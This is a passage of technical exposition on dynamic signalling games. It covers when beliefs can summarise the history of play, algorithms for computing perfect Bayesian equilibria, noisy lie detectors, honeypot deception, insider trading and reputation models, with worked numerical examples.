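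In a correct test, the receiver's strategy stays fixed, and his actions change only when he sees something different. A sender who lies in period 4 will face a distance of 1/2 in period 5, because the receiver has seen the lie by then. He can't see that she intended to lie more often. If she could announce a rule and bind herself to it, like the builder with her coin, he could respond to the rule, but that would be a different game.

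Checking a mixed strategy requires testing every action in the mixture. When malevolent senders lie in period 1 with probability 0.3, as in the earlier case, a lie earns 2.58 and the truth earns 2.29, for an average of 2.37. An analyst who tests only a switch to the truth finds a loss and wrongly accepts the strategy, because switching to the lie gains 0.20.

Equal payoffs within the mixture are not enough either, because an action outside it may earn more. Suppose we solve the indifference equations on the assumption that every malevolent sender has lied by the end of period 4. The receiver's distances are then 0.432, 0.379, 0.298 and 0.191, and a first lie in any of these four periods earns 2.32 over the first five periods. But a sender who is still unexposed in period 5 faces a receiver who is certain that she is benevolent, so her lie in that key period earns the full 5. Checking for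 a deviation at period 4 reveals the mistake. Over periods 4 and 5, the prescribed lie earns 1.90, while telling the truth once more and then lying earns 5.04.

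## When the current belief can replace the whole history

After four true messages in the report game, the receiver remembers four messages, four states and four of his own actions, but he needs only his belief, 0.354, and the current period to choose his next action. The same is true of the entrants in the chain-store game. A belief can't always replace the record of play, though, because even when it summarises all the evidence in that record, players may still base their actions on other details of the history.

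When the receiver knows the strategies, the belief computed by Bayes' rule contains all the information in the history about the sender's type. Whether the players also base their actions only on the belief, usually together with the stage number, depends on the equilibrium. When they do, these are a sufficient statistic for the history, and the players are using Markov strategies.

To update the belief after the next message, the receiver must also know how likely each type is to send that message given the history so far. Suppose two receivers have seen different histories but both think the sender is equally likely to be malevolent or benevolent. A benevolent sender always tells the truth, while a malevolent one would now lie with probability 0.2 after the first history and 0.6 after the second. A true message then lowers the first receiver's belief that the sender is malevolent to 0.44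 and the second's to 0.29. The current belief is therefore enough to compute the next one only if the strategies depend on the past through that belief alone.

Kreps and Wilson call it fortuitous that the chain-store equilibrium has this property, and they warn that such equilibria do not generally exist.

### A best reply that needs only the belief

Half of the behavioural claim is easy to prove. Suppose the receiver's action and his updated belief depend only on the period, his current belief and the current message. If two records lead to the same belief in the same period, a malevolent sender who has seen the same state faces the same reactions after both, now and in every later period. Whatever is optimal for her after one record is therefore optimal after the other, so she has a best reply that ignores the difference between them.

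Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, prove that if all the other players use belief-based strategies, a player has a belief-based best reply, even when she is free to use the whole history. The result holds, under several conditions, for a wide class of games with any number of players.

- The players see the same messages, actions and outcomes. The sender can then work out the receiver's belief, which she needs in order to predict his reaction.
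- Each player's type is either fixed or changes in a way that depends only on its current value and the current actions. If tomorrow's type also depended on last week's, a belief about today's type would not be enough to forecast it.
- The players' types are independent, so a player's own type tells her nothing extra about the others.
- Payoffs add up across stages, so what a player has already earned doesn't affect her later choices. If a sender won a prize for fooling the receiver three times, both players would have to keep count.

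The theorem guarantees at least one belief-based best reply, but other best replies may not be belief-based. When a player is indifferent, she can base her choice on an otherwise irrelevant detail of the history, and the equilibrium may depend on her doing so. We therefore still need to show that all the players have belief-based strategies that are best replies to one another.

### Why the report game also needs the period

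In the published equilibrium of the report game, the belief takes a different value in each of the first five periods, so someone who knew the prior could tell the period from the belief. This is only because there is a single prior. For a key weight of 5, the next table shows what happens if a receiver starts different periods with the same belief of 0.354 that the sender is malevolent. The figures come from applying the earlier indifference equations to the remaining periods.

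| Current period | What lies ahead | Chance that a malevolent sender lies now | Receiver's distance from the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The key period is four periods away | 0.36 | 0.127 |
| 5 | This is the key period | 1 | 0.354 |
| 6 | Fifteen ordinary periods, counting this one | 0.70 | 0.249 |
| 19 | Two ordinary periods, counting this one | 0.71 | 0.252 |
| 20 | This is the last period | 1 | 0.354 |

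In period 1 the sender usually tells the truth, because a lie would spoil her chance in the key period. In periods 5 and 20 she gains nothing by waiting, so she has no such reason to hold back. The receiver therefore needs to know the period as well as his belief to choose a distance.

In the chain-store game, too, strategies must depend on the stage number as well as the belief, because at a belief of 0.1 entrant 4 stays out and entrant 3 enters. The stage number can be left out only if the remaining game is the same at every stage, as in an infinitely repeated game with constant stakes and a constant discount factor.

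### When deterring one entrant does not pay for a fight

The belief and the stage number together can't always replace the history. The standard chain-store solution assumes that the incumbent gains more when an entrant stays out than it loses in a fight, so $a>1$. Kreps and Wilson remark that if $a$ is below 1, an entrant's strategy must depend on the belief and on play in the last $j$ rounds, where $j$ is the smallest whole number with $ja>1$. They don't derive this, but a small example shows why.

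Let $a=0.6$ and $b=1/2$. A weak incumbent loses 1 by fighting and has to keep out two entrants to make up the loss, so $j=2$. As before, a strong incumbent always fights, and we work backwards.

At stages 1 and 2 only a strong incumbent fights, because a weak one has at most one entrant left to deter. Both entrants therefore come in if the belief that the incumbent is strong is below 1/2 and stay out if it is above 1/2. The two stages together are worth 0 to a weak incumbent if the entrants come in and 1.2 if they stay out. At a belief of exactly 1/2 both entrants are indifferent, and the two stages are worth some amount $v$ that depends on how often the entrants stay out.

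Suppose entrant 3 comes in when the belief is positive but below 1/2. As in the standard game, a weak incumbent then has to randomise, so the later stages must be worth exactly 1 to it after a fight. This requires the belief to rise to 1/2 and $v$ to be 1.

At stage 4 a weak incumbent must randomise for the same reason, so its expected payoff from the last three stages after a fight must again be exactly 1.

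| Belief after a fight at stage 4 | What the remaining entrants do | Worth to a weak incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | Entrant 3 stays out, and entrants 2 and 1 come in | 0.6 |
| Exactly 1/2 | Entrant 3 stays out, and entrants 2 and 1 randomise | $0.6+v$ |
| Above 1/2 | All three stay out | 1.8 |

The belief must again rise to 1/2, but $v$ must now be 0.4, because the incumbent has already gained from entrant 3 staying out and needs less reward from the others. Entrant 2 must therefore behave differently in two situations with the same stage and belief. If entrants 2 and 1 each stay out with the same probability $y$, then $v=0.6\,y(1+y)$. This requires $y$ to be 0.88 if the last fight was at stage 3, and 0.46 if it was at stage 4 and entrant 3 then stayed out.

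Both situations can occur in equilibrium. In a five-stage game with a prior of 0.1, entrant 5 comes in, and a fight raises the belief to 1/4, where entrants 4 and 3 are both indifferent. If either comes in and the incumbent fights again, the belief reaches 1/2 before entrant 2 moves, and entrant 2 has to know which of them came in.

When $a>1$, by contrast, a single indifferent entrant can always make up the whole loss from the previous fight by staying out with probability $1/a$.

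### When both sides have something to hide

Kreps and Wilson also study a game in which the incumbent faces the same entrant at every stage and doesn't know whether that entrant is strong or weak. A strong entrant gains from entering even if the incumbent fights, so it always enters. A weak entrant has the payoffs used so far. Two beliefs now summarise past play, the probability $p$ that the incumbent is strong and the probability $q$ that the entrant is strong.

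If the entrant ever stays out, it reveals that it is weak, and the one-sided game follows. If the incumbent ever acquiesces, it reveals that it is weak, and the entrant enters at every later stage. Until one of them gives in, they keep fighting and both reputations rise.

The solution is simplest when the stages are so short that time is continuous. Let $t$ be the time left. Fighting costs a weak incumbent 1 per unit of time, and it earns $at$ if the entrant gives in, so it is indifferent if the entrant gives in at the rate $1/(at)$. Fighting costs a weak entrant $1-b$ per unit of time, and it earns $bt$ if the incumbent gives in, so the incumbent must do so at the rate $(1-b)/(bt)$. By Bayes' rule, $q$ and $p$ grow at these two rates for as long as the fight lasts. Both must reach 1 together, which confines them to the curve

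$$q=p^{\,b/((1-b)a)}.$$

With $a=2$ and $b=1/2$, the curve is $q=\sqrt p$. At $p=0.1$, it passes through $q\approx 0.316$. What happens at the start then depends on the other belief, $q$.

If $q=0.2$, the entrant has the weaker reputation. A weak entrant gives up at once with probability 0.46, and if the entrant comes in, $q$ rises to 0.316. If $q=0.5$, the entrant certainly comes in, and a weak incumbent acquiesces at once with probability 2/3, so a fight raises $p$ to 0.25. An entrant who tracked only the incumbent's reputation could not tell these cases apart.

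Doubt about the entrant also lowers the incumbent's payoff. In a game of length $T$ with $p=0.1$, a weak incumbent earns $2T$ if everybody knows the entrant is weak, but $0.74T$ if $q=0.2$. With separate stages, the curve shifts slightly as the stages run out, so the players need to know the stage number as well as both beliefs.

### When the receiver's belief is itself a secret

In all these games, each side can calculate the other's belief because both have seen the same events. Suppose instead that the receiver in the report game learned the true state only half of the time, and that the sender could not tell when. Suppose also that a malevolent sender lies in period 1 with probability 0.482, as before. If she lies, the receiver's belief that she is malevolent rises to 1 if the receiver learns the state and stays at 0.8 otherwise. If she tells the truth, the belief falls to 0.674 or stays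 at 0.8. Either way, she considers the two beliefs equally likely.

To choose her next message, the sender needs a belief about the receiver's belief. The receiver knows this, so he has to consider what she thinks he has seen, and later messages add further layers of beliefs about beliefs. *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) studies games of this kind, where players have private and imperfect observations and may not see one another's actions. Each player's belief about the others is private information, and it differs from the belief an outsider would form from public events alone.

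### Using the record to reward and punish

Players can also respond to events that reveal nothing about anyone's type. When everybody knows the builder is unscrupulous, the mayors' belief about her never changes. If strategies depended only on that belief, the players would treat every stage of an endless game alike, and the mayors would approve nothing. A patient builder can be kept truthful by the threat that the mayors will ignore her for ever after a lie, but this works only if they respond to the lie even though they learn nothing new about her from it.

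*Information Compression in Dynamic Games* (Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis, 2024) gives a two-stage example with no hidden information. Alice takes either 0 or 1 from Bob. Bob then chooses whether to give Alice a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1, and neither choice affects his own payoff. If Bob ignores what Alice did, she takes 1 and he ends with −1. If he rewards her for taking 0 and penalises her for taking 1, she earns 1 by taking 0 and nothing by taking 1, so she takes 0 and he loses nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, but Bob can get the better one only if his choice depends on her move.

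An analyst who considers only belief-based strategies is therefore choosing among equilibria. Ouyang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that strategies that depend only on what matters for future payoffs are more natural and more plausible in practice. Their argument is strongest when the players cannot easily coordinate on a scheme of punishments. It is weaker for long relationships, where such schemes may be the only reason the sender is honest.

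### Why ordinary dynamic programming stalls

Dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from the last stage, works directly when one person makes all the decisions, but it doesn't directly give us a belief-based equilibrium of a signalling game. In a signalling game, the value of the next stage depends on the next belief, and the next belief depends on how often each type sends each message now, which is what we're trying to find.

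The last two periods of the report game, which both have weight 1, illustrate the problem. In period 20, a malevolent sender who faces a belief $b$ of at most 1/2 always lies and earns $(1-b)^2$. If $b$ is above 1/2, she lies just often enough to keep the receiver at a distance of 1/2 and earns 1/4.

Suppose the belief in period 19 is 0.354 and the sender lies with probability $p$. The receiver's distance is then $d=0.354p$, and after a true message his belief falls to $(0.354-d)/(1-d)$. If she lies, she earns $(1-d)^2+\tfrac14$ over the two periods. If she tells the truth, she earns $d^2$ now plus the value of period 20 at the lower belief.

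Choosing the $p$ with the highest average payoff, while recalculating the receiver's beliefs for each $p$, doesn't give an equilibrium. The best value is about 0.66, which gives the sender 0.813 on average, but at that $p$ a lie earns 0.84 and the truth 0.77, so she would rather lie every time. The method again lets the receiver respond to a change of strategy that he can't see, when an unexpected change in $p$ leaves both his distance and his updating rule as they were.

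Vasal, Sinha and Anastasopoulos (2015), in *A systematic process for evaluating structured perfect Bayesian equilibria in dynamic games*, give this as the reason the player does not face a standard decision problem. She faces one only after the updating rule is fixed, and that rule should be the one consistent with her own equilibrium strategy.

### The backward-forward procedure

Vasal and colleagues turn this observation into an algorithm. Their games have several players with independent types, and everybody sees all actions. Each type's next value depends on its current value and the current actions. They call an equilibrium structured if each player's action depends only on the stage, her current type and the public belief about everyone's types.

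Let $\pi$ be the public belief, and let $\tilde\gamma$ be a candidate rule for the current stage, giving the probability of each action for each type. Let $F(\pi,\tilde\gamma,A)$ be the belief that Bayes' rule produces from $\pi$ after the actions $A$ if everybody follows $\tilde\gamma$.

1. Set the value of the game after the last stage to zero.
2. Go to the last stage that has not yet been solved. For every possible belief $\pi$, not only those that the players will reach, find a rule $\tilde\gamma$ such that, for each player and each of her types $x$,

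$$\tilde\gamma(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\gamma(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb E\Big[R+V\big(F(\pi,\tilde\gamma,A),X'\big)\Big].$$

3. Record the rule and each type's expected payoff under it. These payoffs become the function $V$ for the stage before.
4. Repeat until the first stage is solved.

Here $R$ is the player's payoff in the current stage, $V$ is the value of the remaining stages and $X'$ is her next type. She chooses $\gamma$, which affects which actions occur, but takes as given the $\tilde\gamma$ in the update $F$. A solution is a rule that nobody wants to change when everyone's beliefs assume it. Because $\tilde\gamma$ appears on both sides, the analyst has to solve a fixed-point equation instead of just maximising.

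The forward part is easy. We start from the prior. At each stage, we look up the recorded rule for the current belief, let the players act, and update the belief using the same rule.

The same logic solves period 19 of the report game. If the receiver expects a malevolent sender to lie half of the time, he chooses a distance of 0.177. She then gets 0.93 by lying and 0.65 by telling the truth, so she would always lie. If he expects her always to lie, a true message convinces him that she is benevolent. She then gets 0.67 by lying and 1.13 by telling the truth, so she would never lie. If he expects her to lie with probability $p=0.712$, she gets 0.81 either way, so she is willing to lie with that probability. This is the figure for period 19 in the earlier table. A full solution repeats the search for every other belief and every earlier period.

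Vasal and colleagues prove that every solution the procedure finds is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, even when players can deviate to strategies that use the whole history. They also prove that the procedure can find every structured equilibrium. In an infinite-horizon game with discounting, a single equation, the same at every stage, replaces the backward steps.

They also show that structured strategies can produce any payoffs that general strategies can. But if the original strategies are an equilibrium, the structured ones that reproduce their payoffs need not be. Each player's structured strategy is built from everybody's original strategies, so a deviation by one player no longer corresponds to a deviation by one player in the original game.

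The analyst still has to choose beliefs after unexpected actions. Vasal and colleagues leave the belief about a player's current type unchanged if her action had probability zero, and they note that a different rule would produce different equilibria. Their rule would destroy deterrence in the chain-store example, because it would leave the belief at 0.1, above the limit of 1/16, after an unexpected acquiescence to entrant 10.

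### Noisier observations and hidden actions

The report game falls slightly outside this class, because the players also learn the state after each message. Ouyang and colleagues allow for such public observations, which may be noisy. They split each player's information into a common part, which everybody has, and a private part. A belief computed from the common part plays the role of $\pi$. At each stage, their algorithm looks for strategies and an updating rule that are consistent with each other, a step they say is about as hard as solving a two-stage signalling game.

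When players observe things privately, their private information grows with every stage, and a belief about all of it soon becomes unmanageable. Tavafoghi and colleagues therefore let each player compress her private information before anyone forms beliefs about it. The compression must be mutually consistent, meaning that what a player keeps is enough for her decisions provided that the others compress in the same way. Their results also require that if one player can detect a deviation, all players can detect it at the same time from the common information. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (2023) also compresses private information first and then common information, and gives a method for computing equilibria of this form if they exist.

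Tang and colleagues ask what players can safely forget, whatever strategies they use, and distinguish two standards. Information is mutually sufficient if each player can rely on it alone without loss when all the others do the same with theirs. Every finite game with such information has a sequential equilibrium in which the players use only that information. Information is unilaterally sufficient if a player can rely on it alone without loss whatever the others do. Restricting every player to unilaterally sufficient information preserves all the payoffs that sequential equilibria can produce.

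If Bob forgets Alice's move in the example above, an equilibrium survives, but the one that is better for him disappears. Forgetting her move is therefore mutually sufficient but not unilaterally sufficient. In games with independent types and public actions, a player can forget her own past types without losing any equilibrium payoff, as long as she remembers her current type and the whole public record.

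This guarantee does not extend to weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Suppose a player privately sees a coin toss that affects nothing. Under the weak concept, when something unexpected happens, she may hold one belief after heads and another after tails, and she can use the difference to justify threats that she couldn't otherwise justify. If she forgets the coin, she can no longer justify these threats. Consistency requires the same belief in both cases, so a sequential equilibrium never depends on the coin.

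### When no belief-based equilibrium exists

Neither guarantee holds when the public belief depends on the strategies. The equation in the backward step may have no solution, because the value of the next stage can jump when the belief changes slightly. The usual existence proofs need payoffs that vary continuously with strategies.

Ouyang and colleagues give an example with two users who share a communication channel. If both send a packet at once, the packets collide. In the last period, if a user's rival believes the user has a packet with probability above 2/3, the rival keeps quiet and the user earns 1. Just below 2/3, the rival sends whenever it has a packet, so a user whose rival has a packet half of the time expects to earn 0. The chain-store values jump in the same way, and with $a=0.6$ this jump forces the entrants to remember the last fight.

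Ouyang and colleagues proved that a belief-based equilibrium exists for a subclass of games, including cheap talk, where a player's private information doesn't affect her own payoffs and nobody's actions change how the private information evolves. In the equilibrium they construct, all players ignore their private information, so messages convey nothing. They conjectured that a belief-based equilibrium also exists in their general model. Tang and colleagues report that an earlier example of theirs disproved the conjecture, and they give a simpler counterexample.

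In this game the sender privately sees a number, +1 or −1, with equal probability. She either keeps it or flips its sign, and keeping it earns her a bonus $c$, between 0 and 1/3. The receiver sees whether she kept or flipped the number but never sees the number. He then picks "plus" or "minus". She also earns 2 if he picks "plus" and the number is now +1, 1 if he picks "minus" and it is now −1, and nothing otherwise. He loses whatever she earns, including the bonus.

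The only equilibrium is easy to compute. A sender with +1 keeps it with probability 1/3, and a sender with −1 keeps it with probability 2/3. Whether she keeps or flips, the number is then +1 with probability 1/3. At that belief the receiver is indifferent, since "plus" and "minus" both cost him 2/3 on average. But the sender must be indifferent too, although keeping the number carries a bonus. Let $r$ be the probability that he picks "plus" after she keeps the number and $s$ the probability after she flips it. Her two indifference conditions are

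$$c+2r=1-s,\qquad c+1-r=2s,$$

and the solution is $r=\tfrac13-c$ and $s=\tfrac13+c$. He has to treat the two actions differently while believing exactly the same thing about the number, so no belief-based equilibrium exists.

In this game the receiver could solve the problem by tracking the original number, which was +1 with probability 1/3 if she kept it and 2/3 if she flipped it. Tracking a fixed quantity isn't always enough. In the chain-store game with $a=0.6$, the incumbent's type never changes, but the entrants still need to remember the last fight.

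*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) claims that a structured equilibrium always exists in the class of games covered by the backward-forward procedure. The game with the flipped number is a counterexample in that class, so the claim can't be right as it stands. The proof wrongly assumes that the set of structured strategies is closed, meaning that a sequence of them can't converge to a strategy that isn't structured. A structured strategy may respond differently to two records that lead to slightly different beliefs. Along a sequence of such strategies, the beliefs can converge while the responses stay apart, so the limit strategy responds differently to equal beliefs and is not structured.

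A modeller who wants to use the belief as a summary of the history therefore has to find the equilibrium and check it. If the search fails, the modeller can next try a slightly longer memory, such as one that includes the date of the last fight. Tang and colleagues consider it an open problem to find a summary that depends on the strategies, as a belief does, and still guarantees an equilibrium.

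### Computing an equilibrium on the full tree

The alternative is to keep the whole record and let a computer search the game tree, but the tree grows quickly. If the receiver in the report game could choose only among the eleven actions 0, 0.1, ..., 1, each period would have 44 possible outcomes, and twenty periods would have more than $10^{32}$ possible records. A table with a thousand beliefs for each of the twenty periods would have only 20,000 entries.

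For smaller trees, Konicki and colleagues adapt counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for games such as poker. In the standard method, the computer plays against itself many times. At each decision point it tracks each action's regret, the running total of how much better that action would have done than the strategy it used, and shifts towards the actions with the highest regret. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium.

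The standard method weights regret at a decision point by the chance that the other players' strategies lead there, so it gives little weight to improving play at points they make unlikely. The new algorithm, PBE-CFR, drops this weight and evaluates each action as if the players had already reached the decision point, using the belief held there. After every round, it also recalculates the beliefs, using Bayes' rule at points the current strategies reach. At other points, it spreads the belief evenly over the most plausible histories under Bonanno's ranking.

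The even spread affects which equilibrium the algorithm can find. If the ranking treats the two types' mistakes as equally plausible, entrants give the strong type a probability of 1/2 after an unexpected acquiescence to entrant 10. The probability needed to deter entry is below 1/16, so the algorithm could not settle on Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium.

Konicki and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games the algorithm converges to a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense. The bound on the remaining regret at each decision point shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so running ten times as many rounds reduces it by a factor of about three. Running time grows linearly with the size of the tree and the number of rounds, and quadratically with the largest number of actions at any point.

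For games that are not zero-sum, the evidence is experimental. The tests used simplified models of a bidding game based on the card game Goofspiel, about 1,200 of a three-round version and 800 of a four-round version. In each round, chance draws a hidden outcome, player 1 moves, and player 2 moves after seeing player 1's action. The table shows the largest gain a player could get by changing one action at one decision point, averaged over the models. Total payoffs in these games are on the order of 10.

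| Rounds of computation | Three-round game | Four-round game |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These gains are about a thousandth of the payoffs, so the solutions are close to equilibrium. But ten times as much computation reduced the gain by 30 per cent in the shorter game and 15 per cent in the longer one, far less than the zero-sum bound would suggest. PBE-CFR usually took longer than the standard method, but the running times were of the same order of magnitude.

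Konicki and colleagues also used the algorithm inside a larger procedure for games too big to write down. The procedure solves a simplified model, trains new strategies that do well against the solution, adds them to the model and solves it again. In a version of the bidding game, targeting a perfect Bayesian equilibrium at each step mostly produced better models than targeting an ordinary Nash equilibrium. In a bargaining game where each player could reveal a hidden outside offer, neither target was clearly better. The researchers suggest that beliefs mattered less there because, once the players had revealed their offers, they had no uncertainty left at most decision points.

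## Games in which the receiver sees only noisy evidence of lying

In the report game, the receiver learns the true state after every message, so a single lie proves that the sender is malevolent. Suppose instead that he has only a detector, such as a spam filter or an auditor's spot check. It raises an alarm after a false message with probability $\eta$, the hit rate, and after a true one with probability $\phi$, the false-alarm rate. Honest senders therefore sometimes set off alarms, and some lies go undetected.

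### Updating on the message, then on the evidence

The receiver now updates twice in each stage. He first applies Bayes' rule to the message, as before, which gives $\mu(t\mid h,m)$. He then treats this belief as his starting point and applies the rule to the evidence $e$, which is either an alarm or silence:

$$\mu(t\mid h,m,e)=\frac{\ell(e\mid t,m)\,\mu(t\mid h,m)}{\sum_{t'}\ell(e\mid t',m)\,\mu(t'\mid h,m)}.$$

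Here $\ell(e\mid t,m)$ is the probability of evidence $e$ when type $t$ has sent message $m$. If a share $x$ of that type's messages $m$ are false, an alarm follows with probability $\phi+x(\eta-\phi)$.

Both steps matter in the example of the builder and the mayors. One project in three is good. An honest builder recommends only the good projects, and a dishonest builder also recommends half of the bad ones. The prior probability that the builder is dishonest is 0.2. Mayors never learn how a project turned out, but they all see the alarms of a detector with $\eta=0.9$ and $\phi=0.3$.

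The dishonest builder recommends two thirds of her projects and the honest one recommends a third. A recommendation therefore doubles the odds that the builder is dishonest, and a rejection halves them. Half of the dishonest builder's recommendations are false, so each of her recommendations sets off an alarm with probability 0.6, against 0.3 for the honest builder. An alarm after a recommendation doubles the odds again, and the absence of one multiplies them by 4/7. Neither type ever rejects a good project, so an alarm after a rejection must be a false alarm and doesn't change the odds.

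| Stage | What the mayors see | Belief before | After the message | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendation, no alarm | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 2 | Recommendation, alarm | 0.222 | 0.364 | 0.533 |
| 3 | Rejection, alarm | 0.533 | 0.364 | 0.364 |

The second mayor has heard an alarm from a detector that catches nine lies in ten, yet he should approve the project. Before the alarm, the chance that the recommendation was false was $0.364\times\tfrac12=0.182$. After it, the chance is

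$$\frac{0.182\times0.9}{0.182\times0.9+0.818\times0.3}=0.4,$$

which is still below one half.

How strongly an alarm indicates dishonesty depends on the ratio $\eta/\phi$. An alarm from this detector can at most triple the odds of dishonesty. If $\phi$ were 0, a single alarm would be proof. In period 1 of the report game, learning the truth moves the belief that the sender is malevolent from 0.8 to either 1 or 0.674. If the receiver had only this detector and the sender behaved as before, the belief would move to 0.887 after an alarm and 0.701 without one.

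### How a detector changes a single round

The example took the builder's strategy as given, but a sender who knows about the detector will adapt to it. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, solved a single-round game of this kind and applied it to computer security. A network defender owns a system that is either a real production system or a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers. Production systems normally look active and honeypots inactive, but the defender can make either look like the other at no cost. An attacker sees how the system looks, may also notice signs of a disguise, and then attacks or withdraws. He wants to attack production systems and avoid honeypots, and the defender wants the opposite.

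Because the defender and attacker have opposed interests, the defender never fully reveals whether a system is a production system or a honeypot. When $\eta=0.9$, $\phi=0.3$, and a correct guess earns the attacker 15 for a production system and 22 for a honeypot, the equilibrium depends on the share of honeypots.

| Share of honeypots | What the defender does | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
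| Below 0.09 | Makes all systems look alike, either active or inactive | Always attacks |
| 0.09 to 0.19 | Makes all systems look active | Always attacks |
| 0.19 to 0.67 | Disguises some systems of each type | Uses both the appearance and the alarm |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | Makes all systems look inactive | Always withdraws |
| Above 0.83 | Makes all systems look alike, either active or inactive | Always withdraws |

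In the middle range, making every system look active can't be an equilibrium. The attacker would attack only if he saw no alarm, so a disguised honeypot would fool him only one time in ten. If he also trusted inactive systems that raised no alarm, an undisguised honeypot would fool him three times in ten, because he would take a false alarm as a sign of a disguised production system. The defender would therefore rather leave the honeypot undisguised.

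The defender therefore randomises. When 28 per cent of systems are honeypots, she disguises 53 per cent of the honeypots and 9 per cent of the production systems. The attacker trusts a system's appearance if there is no alarm, but after an alarm he acts as if the appearance is false five times in six.

The balance between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate determines how often the sender tells the truth. The next table compares three detectors with the same difference between the two rates, in the middle range and with equal stakes for the two types. The figures follow from the equilibrium strategies.

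| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of true messages | Chance that the receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Pawlick and colleagues conclude that detectors that raise many alarms encourage honesty. Such detectors do make messages true more often, but a receiver who knows which kind of sender he faces learns as much from one who lies three times in four as from one who tells the truth three times in four. The receiver does best when the detector misses lies as often as it flags true messages.

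A better detector can also help the deceiver, here the defender. Suppose one system in ten is a honeypot. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3, the attacker ignores the evidence and attacks everything. With a rate of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which he follows the detector and correctly identifies nine in ten systems of each type. Out of a hundred systems, he leaves alone nine honeypots and nine production systems. The defender is better off because she loses far more from an attack on a production system than she gains from one on a honeypot.

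The receiver can also gather evidence by choosing to inspect. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) studies a repeated game in which the sender's action stays hidden unless the receiver inspects it. A detected deception ends the relationship or starts a spell of punishment. In equilibrium, the receiver follows a cutoff rule for inspection, and a finite punishment supports the same cutoffs as ending the relationship.

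### Giving information away by using it

An informed player's actions can also reveal what she knows. *Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) analyses a continuous-time game that includes insider trading as a special case. An asset is worth 0 or 1, and only the insider knows which. She can buy or sell at any rate up to $M$. The market sees the flow of orders, which is her trades plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time, and the price reflects the market's belief $q$ that the asset is worth 1.

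Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_0$ be the net buying rates that the market expects from her in the two states, $\delta$ their average weighted by its belief, and $\Delta$ her actual rate. By Bayes' rule, $q$ drifts at the rate

$$\frac{q(1-q)(\delta_1-\delta_0)(\Delta-\delta)}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the asset is worth 1, every purchase earns her money now and raises $q$, which raises the price of later purchases. More noise slows the rise in $q$. If the market expected the same rate in both states, it would learn nothing.

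The equilibrium depends on a single number, $\psi=r\sigma^2/M^2$, where $r$ is the interest rate plus the rate at which the game ends for outside reasons. When $\psi$ is 1 or more, the trader is impatient or her trades are well hidden, and she trades as she would in a single round. If $q=0.2$, for example, she buys at the full rate $M$ when the asset is worth 1 and sells at $M/4$ when it is worth 0, so the market expects no net buying.

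When $\psi$ is below 1, there is a range of beliefs in which she holds back in both states so that her trades reveal less. The range runs from 0.36 to 0.64 for $\psi=0.5$, and from 0.03 to 0.97 for $\psi=0.1$. Outside this range, she trades as much as she can whenever the market's belief is far from the truth.

Her advantage shrinks as she uses it, though the expected time for the market to learn the truth completely is infinite. With no limit on her trading rate and a starting belief of 1/2, the market expects her to earn 99 per cent of her total profit within a little more than $1.5/r$ years, or about 15 years at an interest rate of 10 per cent. If outsiders also exposed such schemes at a rate of 0.2 a year, $r$ would be 0.3 and the time would fall to about five years.

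More noise raises the trader's expected profit before she learns the state, so she is willing to pay for ways to hide her trades. Once she knows the state, more noise can lower her profit. Suppose the asset is worthless and the market is already nearly sure of it. She wants to sell, but extra noise makes the market set an even lower price, so she earns less on each sale.

The insider in this game maximises her profit in both states, so no type is committed to a rule. She can't gain by first building a reputation, as the malevolent sender does by sending true messages, and decides only how fast to use her information.

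### A committed type that sometimes lies

The evidence about a sender's type can be inconclusive even when everyone learns whether each message was true. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, study a sender who may be a committed type that lies at random. Their model fits the builder and the mayors if every project's quality becomes public after the decision. Suppose the committed builder recommends every good project and 40 per cent of the bad ones. A mayor who was sure the builder was this type would follow her advice, since she recommends fewer than half of the bad projects.

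A strategic builder also recommends every good project, but she recommends bad ones more often than the committed type does. If she recommends bad projects half the time, a lie multiplies the odds that she is the committed type by $0.4/0.5=0.8$, and an honest rejection multiplies them by $0.6/0.5=1.2$. A lie therefore lowers her reputation, and later honest rejections can restore it.

Mathevet and colleagues combine proofs with computation to describe the equilibrium that is best for the sender. It has three regions.

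- When her reputation is very high, she recommends every bad project and the mayors still follow her. With these numbers, they can do so only if they think she is the committed type with a probability of at least 5/6.
- At middling reputations she lies at random, and the mayors always follow her. The loss of reputation after a lie is just large enough to cancel the gain from it.
- At low reputations, the loss of reputation alone is too small to restrain her. She lies just often enough to leave the mayors indifferent, and after a lie play moves to a worse equilibrium than the new reputation would allow.

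When everybody knew the builder's type, the punishments for lying cancelled her gains from a random rule. In the middle region, a lower reputation replaces the punishments, and the mayors keep approving her projects.

As the builder becomes more patient, the middle region spreads over almost all reputations, and her probability of lying about a bad project approaches 1/2. She would choose this probability if she could bind herself to a rule, and she approaches it even when the committed type lies much less often. The result assumes that a patient builder lies more often when her reputation is higher, an assumption that the computations support in nearly all cases.

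Her payoff, however, does depend on the committed type. She is indifferent between lying and honesty in the middle region, so we can value her strategy by supposing that she simply keeps her reputation steady. If she recommends a share $x$ of her bad projects, the odds stay level when

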